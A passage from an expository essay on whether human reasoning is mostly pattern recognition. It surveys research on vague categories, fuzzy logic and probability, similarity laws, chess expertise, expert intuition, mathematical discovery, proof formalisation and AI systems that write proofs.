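| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 |

Rosch and Mervis thought this explains why people feel sure a definition exists even when they can't give one. The word "fruit" brings to mind oranges and apples, which share many attributes, and people overlook the olive.

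A category can have atypical members without being vague. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird but clearly a bird. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) looked for doubtful cases. Thirty students answered 540 questions about whether something belonged to a category, then answered them again in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed with each other about bookends, and often with their own earlier answers. According to Noba, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

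Answers chosen by coin toss would differ between the two sessions half the time, so 22% is well short of random. People seem to draw the line in somewhat different places and to stay fairly close to their own line, though nobody's line was sharp.

### A car seat is a chair, and a chair is furniture

If every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases in which people accept both premises but reject the conclusion. In his first experiment, 20 students rated whether various objects belonged to categories such as chairs, beds and lamps, whether those categories were furniture, and whether the objects themselves were furniture. All 20 said that a chair is furniture, but ten said that a car seat is a chair and is not furniture. In a second experiment, 14 of the 15 people who had consistently called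 clocks furniture said that Big Ben is a clock but not furniture.

Such answers made up about 22% of the relevant cases in the first experiment and 21% in the second. These figures do not measure how often chains break in everyday life, because Hampton chose objects that he hoped would break them.

Hampton found that a change in the meaning of the words could explain the results for no more than about half of the objects on which people had split. A car headlight, for example, may be a "lamp" only in a special sense, and nobody ever claimed that lamps in that sense are furniture. People who keep to the ordinary sense should then deny that the headlight is a lamp. For the other objects, such as the deck-chair, people who did not break the chain mostly accepted the object as both a chair and furniture.

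Hampton's explanation is that people judge by overlapping features. Chairs resemble other furniture in having legs and standing in homes, while car seats resemble chairs in having a back and being for sitting on. Because these features differ, a car seat can be close enough to a chair, and a chair close enough to furniture, without the car seat being close enough to furniture. People seem to hear "a chair is furniture" as a statement about typical chairs, and Hampton thought most of them would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. They therefore weren't contradicting themselves, although their judgements didn't follow class inclusion as a logician would define it.

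### Linda the bank teller

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a 31-year-old woman named Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

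Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to people judging probability by how well Linda fits each description. She sounds little like a bank teller and much more like a feminist bank teller.

People make the error less often when a question leads them to think of a group of individuals. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% did. Some critics add that people may take "bank teller" in the Linda problem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That may account for part of the 85%, but it doesn't explain why similar patterns appear when nobody mentions probability.

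*Thinking intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) describes cases where people's judgments about concepts conflict with logic. People judged that chess is not a sport but is "a sport which is a game". Far more people accepted a mushroom as "a fruit or a vegetable" than as a vegetable, although none of them thought it was a fruit. In another study, Martin Jönsson and Hampton asked which is more likely to be true, that all lambs are friendly or that all dirty German lambs are friendly. The first implies the second, so the second is at least as likely. Half the participants called the two equally likely, and nearly all the rest chose the first, presumably because a dirty German lamb is less like the lamb they had in mind.

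All this supports the positive half of the first premise much better than the card and syllogism tasks did. People do judge membership, and sometimes probability, by resemblance to typical cases.

### The heap

Formal theories of vague concepts face a puzzle that the ancient Greeks knew. A thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. So 999 grains make a heap, as do 998, and after 999 such removals a single grain makes a heap. Each step is an application of modus ponens, a rule of inference that almost everyone accepts.

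A logician can avoid the conclusion by denying that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, this implies that some exact number of grains makes a heap and one fewer does not. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts this and holds that nobody can know the number. Many people find his view hard to believe, because it is unclear how people's use of the word "heap" could make the number 412 rather than 411.

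This matters because most formal theories of reasoning, including standard logic, start from propositions that are either true or false. Probability theory in its usual form does too, since it assigns a probability to a proposition being true but assumes that the proposition is either true or false. Defining the terms more carefully is of limited help. Sowa (1990), in *Crystallizing Theories out of Knowledge Soup*, argued that the problem comes from the complexity of the world rather than from sloppy language. A programmer who replaces the English phrase "body part" with a logical symbol still has to decide whether hair and fingernails count. Sowa attributed part of the problem to using discrete words or symbols to describe a world that varies continuously.

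### Degrees of truth

In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed a theory of fuzzy sets, in which things can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. In the corresponding fuzzy logic, statements can be partly true. Its standard rules are short:

- The truth of "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A.
- The truth of "A and B" is the smaller of the two truth values.
- The truth of "A or B" is the larger of the two.

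Fuzzy logic has a neat explanation of the heap paradox. Suppose that "n grains make a heap" has truth n/1000. Under a rule due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" is fully true unless B is less true than A, in which case its truth is 1 minus the difference. Each step from n grains to n − 1 is then 0.999 true, which is why it looks acceptable. But each step also loses 0.001, so after 999 steps down from 1000 grains, the conclusion that one grain makes a heap is only 0.001 true.

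Assigning numerical degrees of truth to vague statements introduces a lot of false precision. Nobody can say why a pile should be a heap to degree 0.62 and not 0.61, and there is still an exact point at which "heap" stops being fully true of a pile. Perhaps the numbers only represent an ordering, in which bigger piles are more heap-like.

A study by Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier shows both a success and a failure of the rules. Participants looked at a picture of five men and judged statements about one of middling height. Hampton reports that 45% agreed that he was "tall and not tall", which classical logic counts as false of everybody. If he is tall to degree 0.5, fuzzy logic makes the statement 0.5 true, which fits this result fairly well. However, 16 participants judged both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" false, and 11 of them judged "he is tall and not tall" true. The minimum rule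 can't account for those 11 responses, because under it a combination can never be truer than its weaker part.

### The pet fish problem

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the best-known objection to this rule. A guppy is an odd example of a pet, since most people think first of dogs and cats. It is only a fair example of a fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose people would give these ratings, which are invented for illustration:

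| | As a pet | As a fish | Minimum of the two | As a pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Salmon | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The minimum rule gives an accurate rating for the salmon but one that is far too low for the guppy. Multiplying the two ratings lowers the guppy's result to 0.18, and averaging them gives only 0.45. Any rule whose result falls between the two ratings, or below them, will also rate the guppy too low.

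A defender of fuzzy logic can answer that these numbers measure typicality, whereas the logic is about truth. A guppy in a tank is certainly a pet and certainly a fish, so both truth values are 1, and so is their minimum. This answer seems right about the guppy, but it doesn't explain chess, where people judged membership and put chess in the combined category after leaving it out of one of the parts. The mushroom example raises the same problem for the "or" rule.

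Probability theory does not fit those judgements either. It does have one advantage, which Sowa pointed out for "or". The fuzzy rule needs only the two truth values, but the probability of "A or B" is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the last term depends on how A and B are related. Two numbers are not enough to find it. Still, the probability of "A and B" can never exceed the probability of A, and this is the law that people broke over Linda.

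Hampton's alternative combines features instead of numbers. The concept of a pet fish takes "has an owner" from pets and "has gills" from fish. It drops "warm and cuddly", because things that live in water aren't, and "eaten with fries", because people don't eat their pets. It also gains "lives in an aquarium", which isn't generally true of either pets or fish. This account correctly treats a guppy as a good example of a pet fish, but each of these decisions relies on general knowledge about water, pets and food, which nobody has reduced to a short rule.

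### Ngo's case against propositions

In a 2024 essay, which followed his 2020 critique of ideal Bayesian reasoning, Ngo drew a general lesson from vagueness. He argued against Bayesianism as an account of how people should ideally reason. On this account, people should give each proposition a degree of belief that obeys the laws of probability and update it on evidence by Bayes' theorem. Ngo objected to the propositions, whereas most critics attack the degrees of belief or the updating.

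Ngo's first claim was that statements can be true to a degree, and he gave several reasons besides vagueness. "The shop is 500 metres away" may be roughly true but strictly false. Whether there is water in the refrigerator depends on the context. In an example he took from the writer David Chapman, someone answers yes because there is water in the cells of an eggplant. Some sentences are closer to nonsense than to falsehood. Ngo did not recommend fuzzy logic as it stands, and he admitted he could not say what it means for a statement to be true to a particular degree.

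Ngo's second claim was that people should reason in terms of models, meaning structures that represent some aspect of the world, such as a sphere that stands for the Earth or a set of equations for the weather. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true. But every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so the statement implies that the Earth has no mountains. A classical logician would say that the statement is false. Ngo preferred to separate the exact claim about the sphere from a looser claim about how well the sphere fits the Earth. The sphere is closer to the truth than a flat disc, and it is useful for astronomy but not for finding somewhere to ski.

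He also complained that Bayesianism explains little about where models come from. Evidence that rules out half the possibilities is worth one bit, which is a helpful measure for guessing a stranger's name. But if each doctoral student in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards unifying gravity with quantum mechanics, physicists would have finished long ago. Most of the work is inventing a theory that nobody had considered.

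This last complaint seems the most serious of the three, and it does not depend on vagueness. A person could define every term exactly and still not know which hypotheses to consider. Ngo took the success of probability theory in simple cases as encouragement to look for a formal account of the general case, so his essay is not an argument that no such account exists.

### Clusters and contexts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Ngo had identified real problems but that degrees of truth do not help with them. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, it is useful to know how many metres off the figure might be. If a word has several meanings, a listener wants to know which one the speaker intended. A truth value of 0.7 gives neither the possible error in metres nor the intended meaning.

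Wentworth's treatment of vague categories was to regard them as clusters, which ordinary probability handles well. Suppose that cups average 8 cm across and bowls 14 cm, that both kinds vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that they are equally common. For a vessel 10 cm across, Bayes' theorem gives

P(cup) = e^(−(10 − 8)²/8) / (e^(−(10 − 8)²/8) + e^(−(10 − 14)²/8)) ≈ 0.82

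At 11 cm the probability is exactly one half. The calculation is exact and no statement in it is partly true, even though the border between cups and bowls is vague.

Ngo was not persuaded, and gave the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend may never have considered whether this includes a future in which people have engineered themselves into a different species, or one in which they are all frozen and awaiting revival. In that case, Ngo argued, there is no fact about whether the statement covers those futures. Wentworth answered that a Bayesian model can include a variable for what the friend meant, and that this variable may stay uncertain even for someone who knows the complete physical state of the friend's brain. He compared this to a simple statistical model of a gas, in which knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty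 about the temperature.

Both positions use a graded quantity that no further fact would settle, but they differ over how such quantities combine. If a man is a borderline case of "tall", the statement "he is tall and not tall" has a probability of 0, but in fuzzy logic it is 0.5 true. The answers of the 45% who accepted that statement seem to support fuzzy logic, unless those people meant that he is tall by one standard and not by another, which Wentworth's approach can accommodate.

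Demski defended fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction. He agreed that meaning depends on context, and thought that degrees of truth capture one limited form of this dependence. People may disagree about who counts as bald, but they can agree that anyone who calls Jeff bald must also call Sid bald. The degrees rank Sid as balder than Jeff, and context determines how high a degree counts as bald. Other kinds of context-dependence, like that of the water in the eggplant, would need separate treatment.

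Several participants thought that people could avoid the problem by asking each other to be more precise. Demski replied that speakers often do not have the information that would resolve the ambiguity, because they also think in vague concepts. Any words they use to explain "bald" will also be somewhat vague. His more technical reason was that a reasoner who can talk about the truth of its own beliefs can form the sentence "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. With degrees of truth, its value v only has to satisfy v = 1 − v, so v = 0.5. For this solution to work, the logic must exclude some sharp concepts, such as "not completely true", that would bring the paradox back.

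None of these proposals is a complete theory of vague language. But the cluster model and fuzzy logic both represent blurred boundaries in a few lines, which shows that vagueness alone does not prevent such a theory.

### Short laws of similarity

Stronger evidence comes from experiments on generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new thing as one has responded to similar things before. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard of Stanford University proposed a universal law of generalisation:

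g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance between two items in a psychological space where similar items lie close together, k is a positive constant, and g is the strength of the tendency to treat the second item like the first. If generalisation falls by half over a given distance, it falls by half again over the next equal distance.

Shepard inferred the distances from data on how often people or animals responded to one item as they did to another. He used a computer method that placed the items so that generalisation decreased as distance increased, without assuming any particular shape for the curve. In about a dozen data sets, including human responses to shapes and speech sounds and pigeons' responses to colours, the curve was close to exponential.

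He also had an explanation. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Berries of some range of colours are poisonous, and the bird knows only that the range includes this one. Along a single dimension, let the range have length s, and let it be equally likely to lie in any position that includes the first berry. A second berry at distance d then falls inside the range with probability (s − d)/s, or 0 if s is less than d. For s = 4 and d = 1, the probability is 3/4. Since the bird does not know s, it should average over the possible lengths:

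g(d) = ∫ p(s) (s − d)/s ds, for s from d upwards

If the lengths follow the distribution p(s) = k²s e^(−ks), the answer is exactly e^(−kd). Shepard showed that many other distributions give nearly the same curve, so a sensible guesser would arrive at a roughly exponential curve whatever the subject matter.

Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model (1986) extends this to categories. It builds on a theory by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, in which people store the examples they have met and compare new items with them, without forming a definition or a summary. In Nosofsky's version the probability of putting item x in category A is

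P(A) = (sum of e^(−c·d) over stored examples of A) / (sum of e^(−c·d) over all stored examples)

where d is the distance from x to each example and c, the sensitivity, says how quickly similarity fades. The distance is a weighted sum of the differences on each feature, in the simplest case:

d = w₁ × (difference on feature 1) + w₂ × (difference on feature 2) + …

The weights represent how much attention a person pays to each feature, and they add up to 1.

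Suppose someone remembers one cup and one bowl, and a new vessel lies at distance 1 from the cup and 2 from the bowl. With a sensitivity of 1, the similarities are e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 and e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, so

P(cup) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135) ≈ 0.73

With a sensitivity of 3 the probability rises to 0.95. If the person chose afresh each time, they would give different answers in two sessions about 39% of the time at a probability of 0.73, and about 2% of the time at 0.99. The model therefore implies that people will waver over borderline items and be consistent about clear ones, as McCloskey and Glucksberg found. It can also explain why people disagree with each other more than with themselves, since different people have stored different examples.

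Most tests of the exemplar model use artificial categories that are much simpler than "furniture". Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to check whether similarity also governs everyday categories. If people classify by similarity to a typical case, they should be more likely to accept more typical items as members. The data mostly followed this pattern, but some items departed from it systematically, especially unfamiliar items, items that people merely associated with the category, and items whose appearance was at odds with what they really were.

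Shepard's and Nosofsky's formulas are compact theories of pattern recognition in the sense defined at the start. Each takes a line or two and makes numerical predictions. The second premise, that no compact theory can describe this kind of thinking, therefore looks false as a claim about all such thinking.

### Where the features come from

The formulas take the distances as given, however, and a distance is only defined once someone has chosen the features. Hampton makes the point that similarity is notoriously unconstrained until one says in what respects the things are similar. A whale shows how much depends on this. Suppose that in shape and habitat it lies at distance 1 from a typical fish and 4 from a typical mammal, and that in anatomy and breeding the distances are the other way round. With a sensitivity of 1 and one stored example of each, the exemplar model gives:

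| Weight on shape and habitat | Weight on anatomy and breeding | Distance to fish | Distance to mammal | P(fish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

An experimenter can estimate the weights from a person's answers, but the model does not predict them in advance, and they vary in ways that are hard to foresee. Hampton told participants about an animal that had two zebra parents but, after a special diet, looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third said that it was really a zebra, so appearance outweighed parentage for most of them, which many theorists would not have expected. Lawrence Barsalou found that American students changed their ratings of how typical examples were when they took the point of view of, say, a Chinese person.

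Wentworth's clusters have the same gap. Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay objected that clustering will not reproduce human categories unless somebody picks the right features first, and that taking those features from how people talk would copy the categories rather than derive them. The features that separate cups from bowls can be measured with a ruler, but nobody has a list of the features for "fair", "furniture" or "a promising line of research", let alone their weights. People learn these from experience, as neural networks learn theirs from training data. A defender of the second premise can therefore reply, as with the probabilities in the swan example, that the real complexity is in the learned features and weights.

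## Pattern recognition in experts and mathematicians

Most participants in the experiments on cards, syllogisms and categories had no special training for the task. Skilled people might think differently. A chess master might be stronger than an amateur because she calculates further ahead, and a mathematician might reach a theorem by deducing each line from the last. If so, the first premise would describe people only when they lack skill at the task.

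### Chess positions after five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters quickly thought of good moves to examine, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones. The masters considered about as many possibilities as the weaker players did and looked no further ahead.

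De Groot also showed players a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with one master, one strong amateur and one beginner. They used positions from real games and shuffled positions, in which the same pieces stood on random squares.

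| Recalled correctly after five seconds | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game, 24–26 pieces | 16 pieces | 8 pieces | 4 pieces |
| Real positions from a puzzle book, with no exchange under way | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Shuffled middle-game positions | 2 pieces | 2.5 pieces | 3 pieces |

The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were shuffled, so he did not simply have a better memory. He had not memorised whole games either. He recognised four of the nine puzzle positions but recalled them only slightly better than the other five.

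Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembers each as a single unit, which they called a chunk. If short-term memory holds about five chunks of four or five pieces each, a master can remember 20 pieces or more. A beginner has to remember most pieces one by one, and so remembers far fewer.

To find out where one chunk ends and the next begins, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. The players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that masters' chunks were considerably larger than those of the master in the 1973 study.

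The finding that skill doesn't help players recall shuffled boards became a textbook fact, although it came from very few players and turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with shuffled positions. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group doing better in at least 12 of the 13 would be 0.0017. But the advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher, which is a large gap in strength, recalls about one more piece on a shuffled board and five more on a real one.

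This correction supports the idea of chunks. Shuffling destroys the overall sense of a position, but a few small patterns still occur by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same thing in fields such as music and programming. Experts did better than novices on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished.

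### A short program with 300,000 patterns

Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon built the chunking idea into a computer program called CHREST, which learns chess patterns by looking at positions from masters' games. At each step it "looks" at one square and takes in the pieces up to two squares away. It sorts these pieces through a branching series of tests, each of which asks what the next piece is and where it stands. The tests lead to the most similar pattern that the program has stored, and one of two things can then happen:

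- **The stored pattern is incomplete.** Suppose the program has stored a white king on g1 with a pawn on f2, and the board also has a pawn on g2. The program adds the extra pawn to the pattern.
- **The stored pattern conflicts with the board.** Suppose the pattern has a pawn on h3, but the board has it on h2. The program adds a new branch, so that next time it can tell the two patterns apart.

In CHREST, some large patterns that keep recurring with variations become templates. A template has a fixed core and some open slots, such as one for the square where the white rook stands. CHREST can hold three patterns in short-term memory. It takes 8 seconds of simulated time to create a new branch, 2 seconds to extend a pattern and a quarter of a second to fill a slot.

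Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, compared the program with 20 players who saw positions for between 1 and 60 seconds. They trained three versions, with 500, 10,000 and 300,000 patterns, and chose these sizes to match roughly how well the three groups of players did after five seconds. The other exposure times are therefore a better test. These are the percentages of pieces recalled after one second, according to curves fitted to all the results:

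| | Players, real positions | CHREST, real positions | Players, shuffled | CHREST, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong amateurs / 500 patterns | 25 | 30 | 9 | 13 |
| Experts / 10,000 patterns | 34 | 44 | 15 | 16 |
| Masters / 300,000 patterns | 71 | 55 | 19 | 18 |

The program does very well on shuffled boards. On real boards it gets the order right but falls well short of human masters. After ten seconds, the masters recalled 92% and the program 84%. Without the slots, the program's score fell to about 65%.

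Like AlphaZero, CHREST learns a large amount of content with a short procedure. Describing the procedure takes a few pages, but listing the 300,000 patterns it has learned, at 50 to a page, would take 6,000.

However, CHREST's designers chose its features, so it did not have to discover which ones matter. It describes a position as a list of pieces and squares, and doesn't represent threats or plans, which human players presumably notice. It also models only memory for positions, which is just one part of playing chess.

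Strong players also calculate, and it helps them. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked players to think aloud about difficult positions and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final choice was better on average, for both experts and weaker players. But recognition without calculation can also produce very strong play. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the evaluations of moves that a leading chess program had reached by searching ahead. The network did not search ahead when it played, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people.

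### When to trust an expert's intuition

Chess may be unusual because its rules are fixed and nothing is hidden. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who must decide within seconds on incomplete information. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 firefighters who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each recounted a difficult incident, and the researchers identified 156 points at which the commander could have done something else.

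The commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised the type of situation and took the usual action for it. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the researchers recall that the firefighters at first denied having made any decisions and said they had just followed procedures.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. A commander thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, he does it, and if he foresees a problem, he changes it or considers the next most plausible action. Recognition supplies the option, and imagining the consequences provides a rough check. Most such checks are not formal deductions, though they sometimes involve ruling out a possibility or reasoning conditionally.

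Memories of an emergency are imperfect evidence, since people may forget options they considered briefly. The researchers tried to correct for this. They first asked questions that invited the commanders to describe deliberate comparisons, and asked about other strategies only when those questions failed to elicit any. They also had to work out many of the alternatives themselves, because the commanders had rarely thought of any.

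Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, which made him an obvious opponent for Klein, but when the two compared their views they found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition (summarised in Maital 2009). The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities, which in practice means long experience with quick, clear feedback. A poker player can meet both conditions even though luck decides many hands, because good play still wins more often over time.

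Feeling certain about a judgment does not make it reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 study that bears on the second premise, that reasoning of this kind has no compact theory. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. On new patients, these formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because people may judge the same case differently on another day, which a formula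 never does.

So a formula with 11 weights captured most of what was useful in these experts' intuition. This doesn't show that a similar formula would work for fire commanders. The clinicians received their evidence as 11 numbers, whereas a commander has to notice what is relevant in a burning building.

### Dreyfus's argument against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew a more radical lesson from expertise. From the 1960s he argued that AI researchers were wrong to assume that people act intelligently by following rules, whether consciously or not. Any practical rule, such as "keep a safe distance from the car in front", has exceptions. A second rule could specify when the exceptions apply, but it would have exceptions of its own. At some point a person must simply see what the situation requires, and Dreyfus thought this ability does not consist of further rules.

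In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages of acquiring a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave her. With experience she starts listening to the engine, and as an expert she changes gear without thinking about it. The brothers also described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he did not need conscious analysis to play well, but it reveals little about what his brain was doing unconsciously.

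The argument works well against programs in which people write down all the expert's rules, including projects like Cyc that try to write out common sense by hand. It is much weaker against theories of learning. CHREST follows exact rules for storing and sorting patterns, but none of these rules is about how to play chess. Its chess knowledge is in the patterns it has learned. A neural network likewise computes by fixed arithmetic, and no programmer specifies when a rule has an exception. The regress that Dreyfus described can end in a trained skill, and a short theory may still explain the training.

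Dreyfus came to see neural networks as more promising than hand-written rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do, because what counts as similar depends on human bodies, needs and interests. This serious objection resembles the earlier one that theories of similarity leave unexplained where the features come from. Still, large language models have acquired much of people's sense of similarity from text alone, which suggests that learning much of it doesn't require a human body.

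Sala and Gobet raise a different objection to Dreyfus's view that experts take in a situation as a whole. Experts remember shuffled chessboards slightly better than novices do, even though these boards have no meaningful whole to perceive. Small stored patterns, rather than holistic perception, explain this advantage.

### How mathematicians find and understand proofs

Mathematics should be the hardest case for the claim that people mostly reason informally, because mathematicians accept a theorem only when someone has proved it. But the mathematician George Pólya argued in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) that proofs give a misleading picture of how mathematicians work. He distinguished demonstrative reasoning (roughly, formal deduction), which makes a result certain, from plausible reasoning, which leads people to guess the result and how its proof might go.

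One of Pólya's examples is Leonhard Euler's discovery, in the 1730s, of the exact value of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

where the denominators are the square numbers. Euler knew that

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

and that this is zero when x is π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. An ordinary polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors that correspond to the places where it is zero. Euler guessed that the same holds for this infinite expression:

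sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² term of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). On the left, the x² term is −1/6. If the two sides are equal, then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.644934

This was not a proof, because the zeros of a function alone do not determine the coefficients of its series. Multiplying sin x / x by eˣ, for example, gives a function with the same zeros but a different series. But Euler had already calculated the sum to several decimal places, and his new result matched that value. He also tried the method on a series whose sum was known and got the right answer. These successes gave him good reason to believe the result years before he had a satisfactory proof.

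Pólya described the pattern behind such checks. If A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. As a deduction this would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but probability theory justifies it as a plausible inference. When A implies B,

P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a conjecture has a probability of 0.1. Confirming a consequence that had a probability of 0.8 raises the conjecture's probability only to 0.125, while confirming one that had a probability of 0.2 raises it to 0.5. A surprising success, such as a match to six decimal places, therefore supports a conjecture much more than an expected success does. Pólya used the formula only to show whether evidence supports or weakens a conjecture and roughly when that evidence is strong, because he doubted that people could assign honest numerical probabilities to their conjectures. The formula also doesn't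 explain how Euler came to think of sin x as a polynomial.

The geometer William Thurston made a similar point about understanding in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He listed several ways mathematicians think of a derivative, including as the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, a rule for manipulating symbols, and what a curve looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. All of these can fit the same formal definition, but a person who knows only the definition will miss problems that the other ways make easy. Thurston thought mathematicians rely on language, spatial sense, metaphor and a feeling for processes as well as logic.

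Thurston also thought that mathematical results are reliable mainly because people think about the ideas carefully and critically, not because they check formal arguments line by line. Specialists can explain to each other in minutes what a reader from a neighbouring field might need days to extract from a paper. Early in his career he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and then watched other people leave the subject. They had wanted a way of thinking they could use themselves, and the proofs had not given them one. When he later worked on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others understand the background.

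Pólya and Thurston reported from experience, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. The work it takes to write a proof out in full is a more objective test.

### The cost of a fully formal proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language, accepting a step only if it follows by the rules. If published proofs were already almost formal, translating them would be routine typing. Mathematicians have found it to be far more work than that:

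| Mathematics | Informal version | Work needed to formalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate textbook | One page | About one working week, on Freek Wiedijk's 2008 estimate |
| Odd order theorem, about the structure of certain finite groups | About 250 pages (1963) | Six years for a team led by Georges Gonthier, finished in 2012 |
| Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres | About 300 pages and long computer calculations (1998) | Eleven years and more than 20 people, finished in 2014 |
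| Marton's conjecture, about sets of numbers with many coincident sums | 33 pages (2023) | About three weeks for a group of volunteers |

Wiedijk also found that the formal version of a text was about four times as long as the original. The extra length doesn't seem enough to explain a week per page. Much of the effort goes into choosing definitions that the computer can use and proving facts that any trained reader sees at once. The later projects were quicker partly because volunteers had already built large libraries of such facts. The time needed therefore reflects missing groundwork as well as the informality of the original proofs.

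Thomas Hales began the Kepler project because referees spent years on his original proof and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Large formalisation projects have generally found gaps and slips much more often than false theorems. So Thurston seems right that careful informal thinking is reliable, even though it leaves out most of the steps.

### AI systems that write proofs

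AI systems now provide evidence from outside human psychology. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, works in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A neural network proposes possible next steps in a proof, a search procedure tries the promising ones, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The system trained on about 80 million problems that another model had translated into Lean. Whenever it found a valid proof, training made the network more likely to propose similar steps.

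DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together the programs scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, but some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all.

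In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English, with no proof assistant to check the steps, and human graders marked the results. A network trained largely on text can evidently learn to produce long, valid arguments. This fits Ngo's suggestion that explicit reasoning may be a kind of pattern recognition.

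Research problems are harder to mark than competition problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, announced progress on ten long-standing open problems. According to the company's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, people then used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it translated them into a formal language only afterwards.

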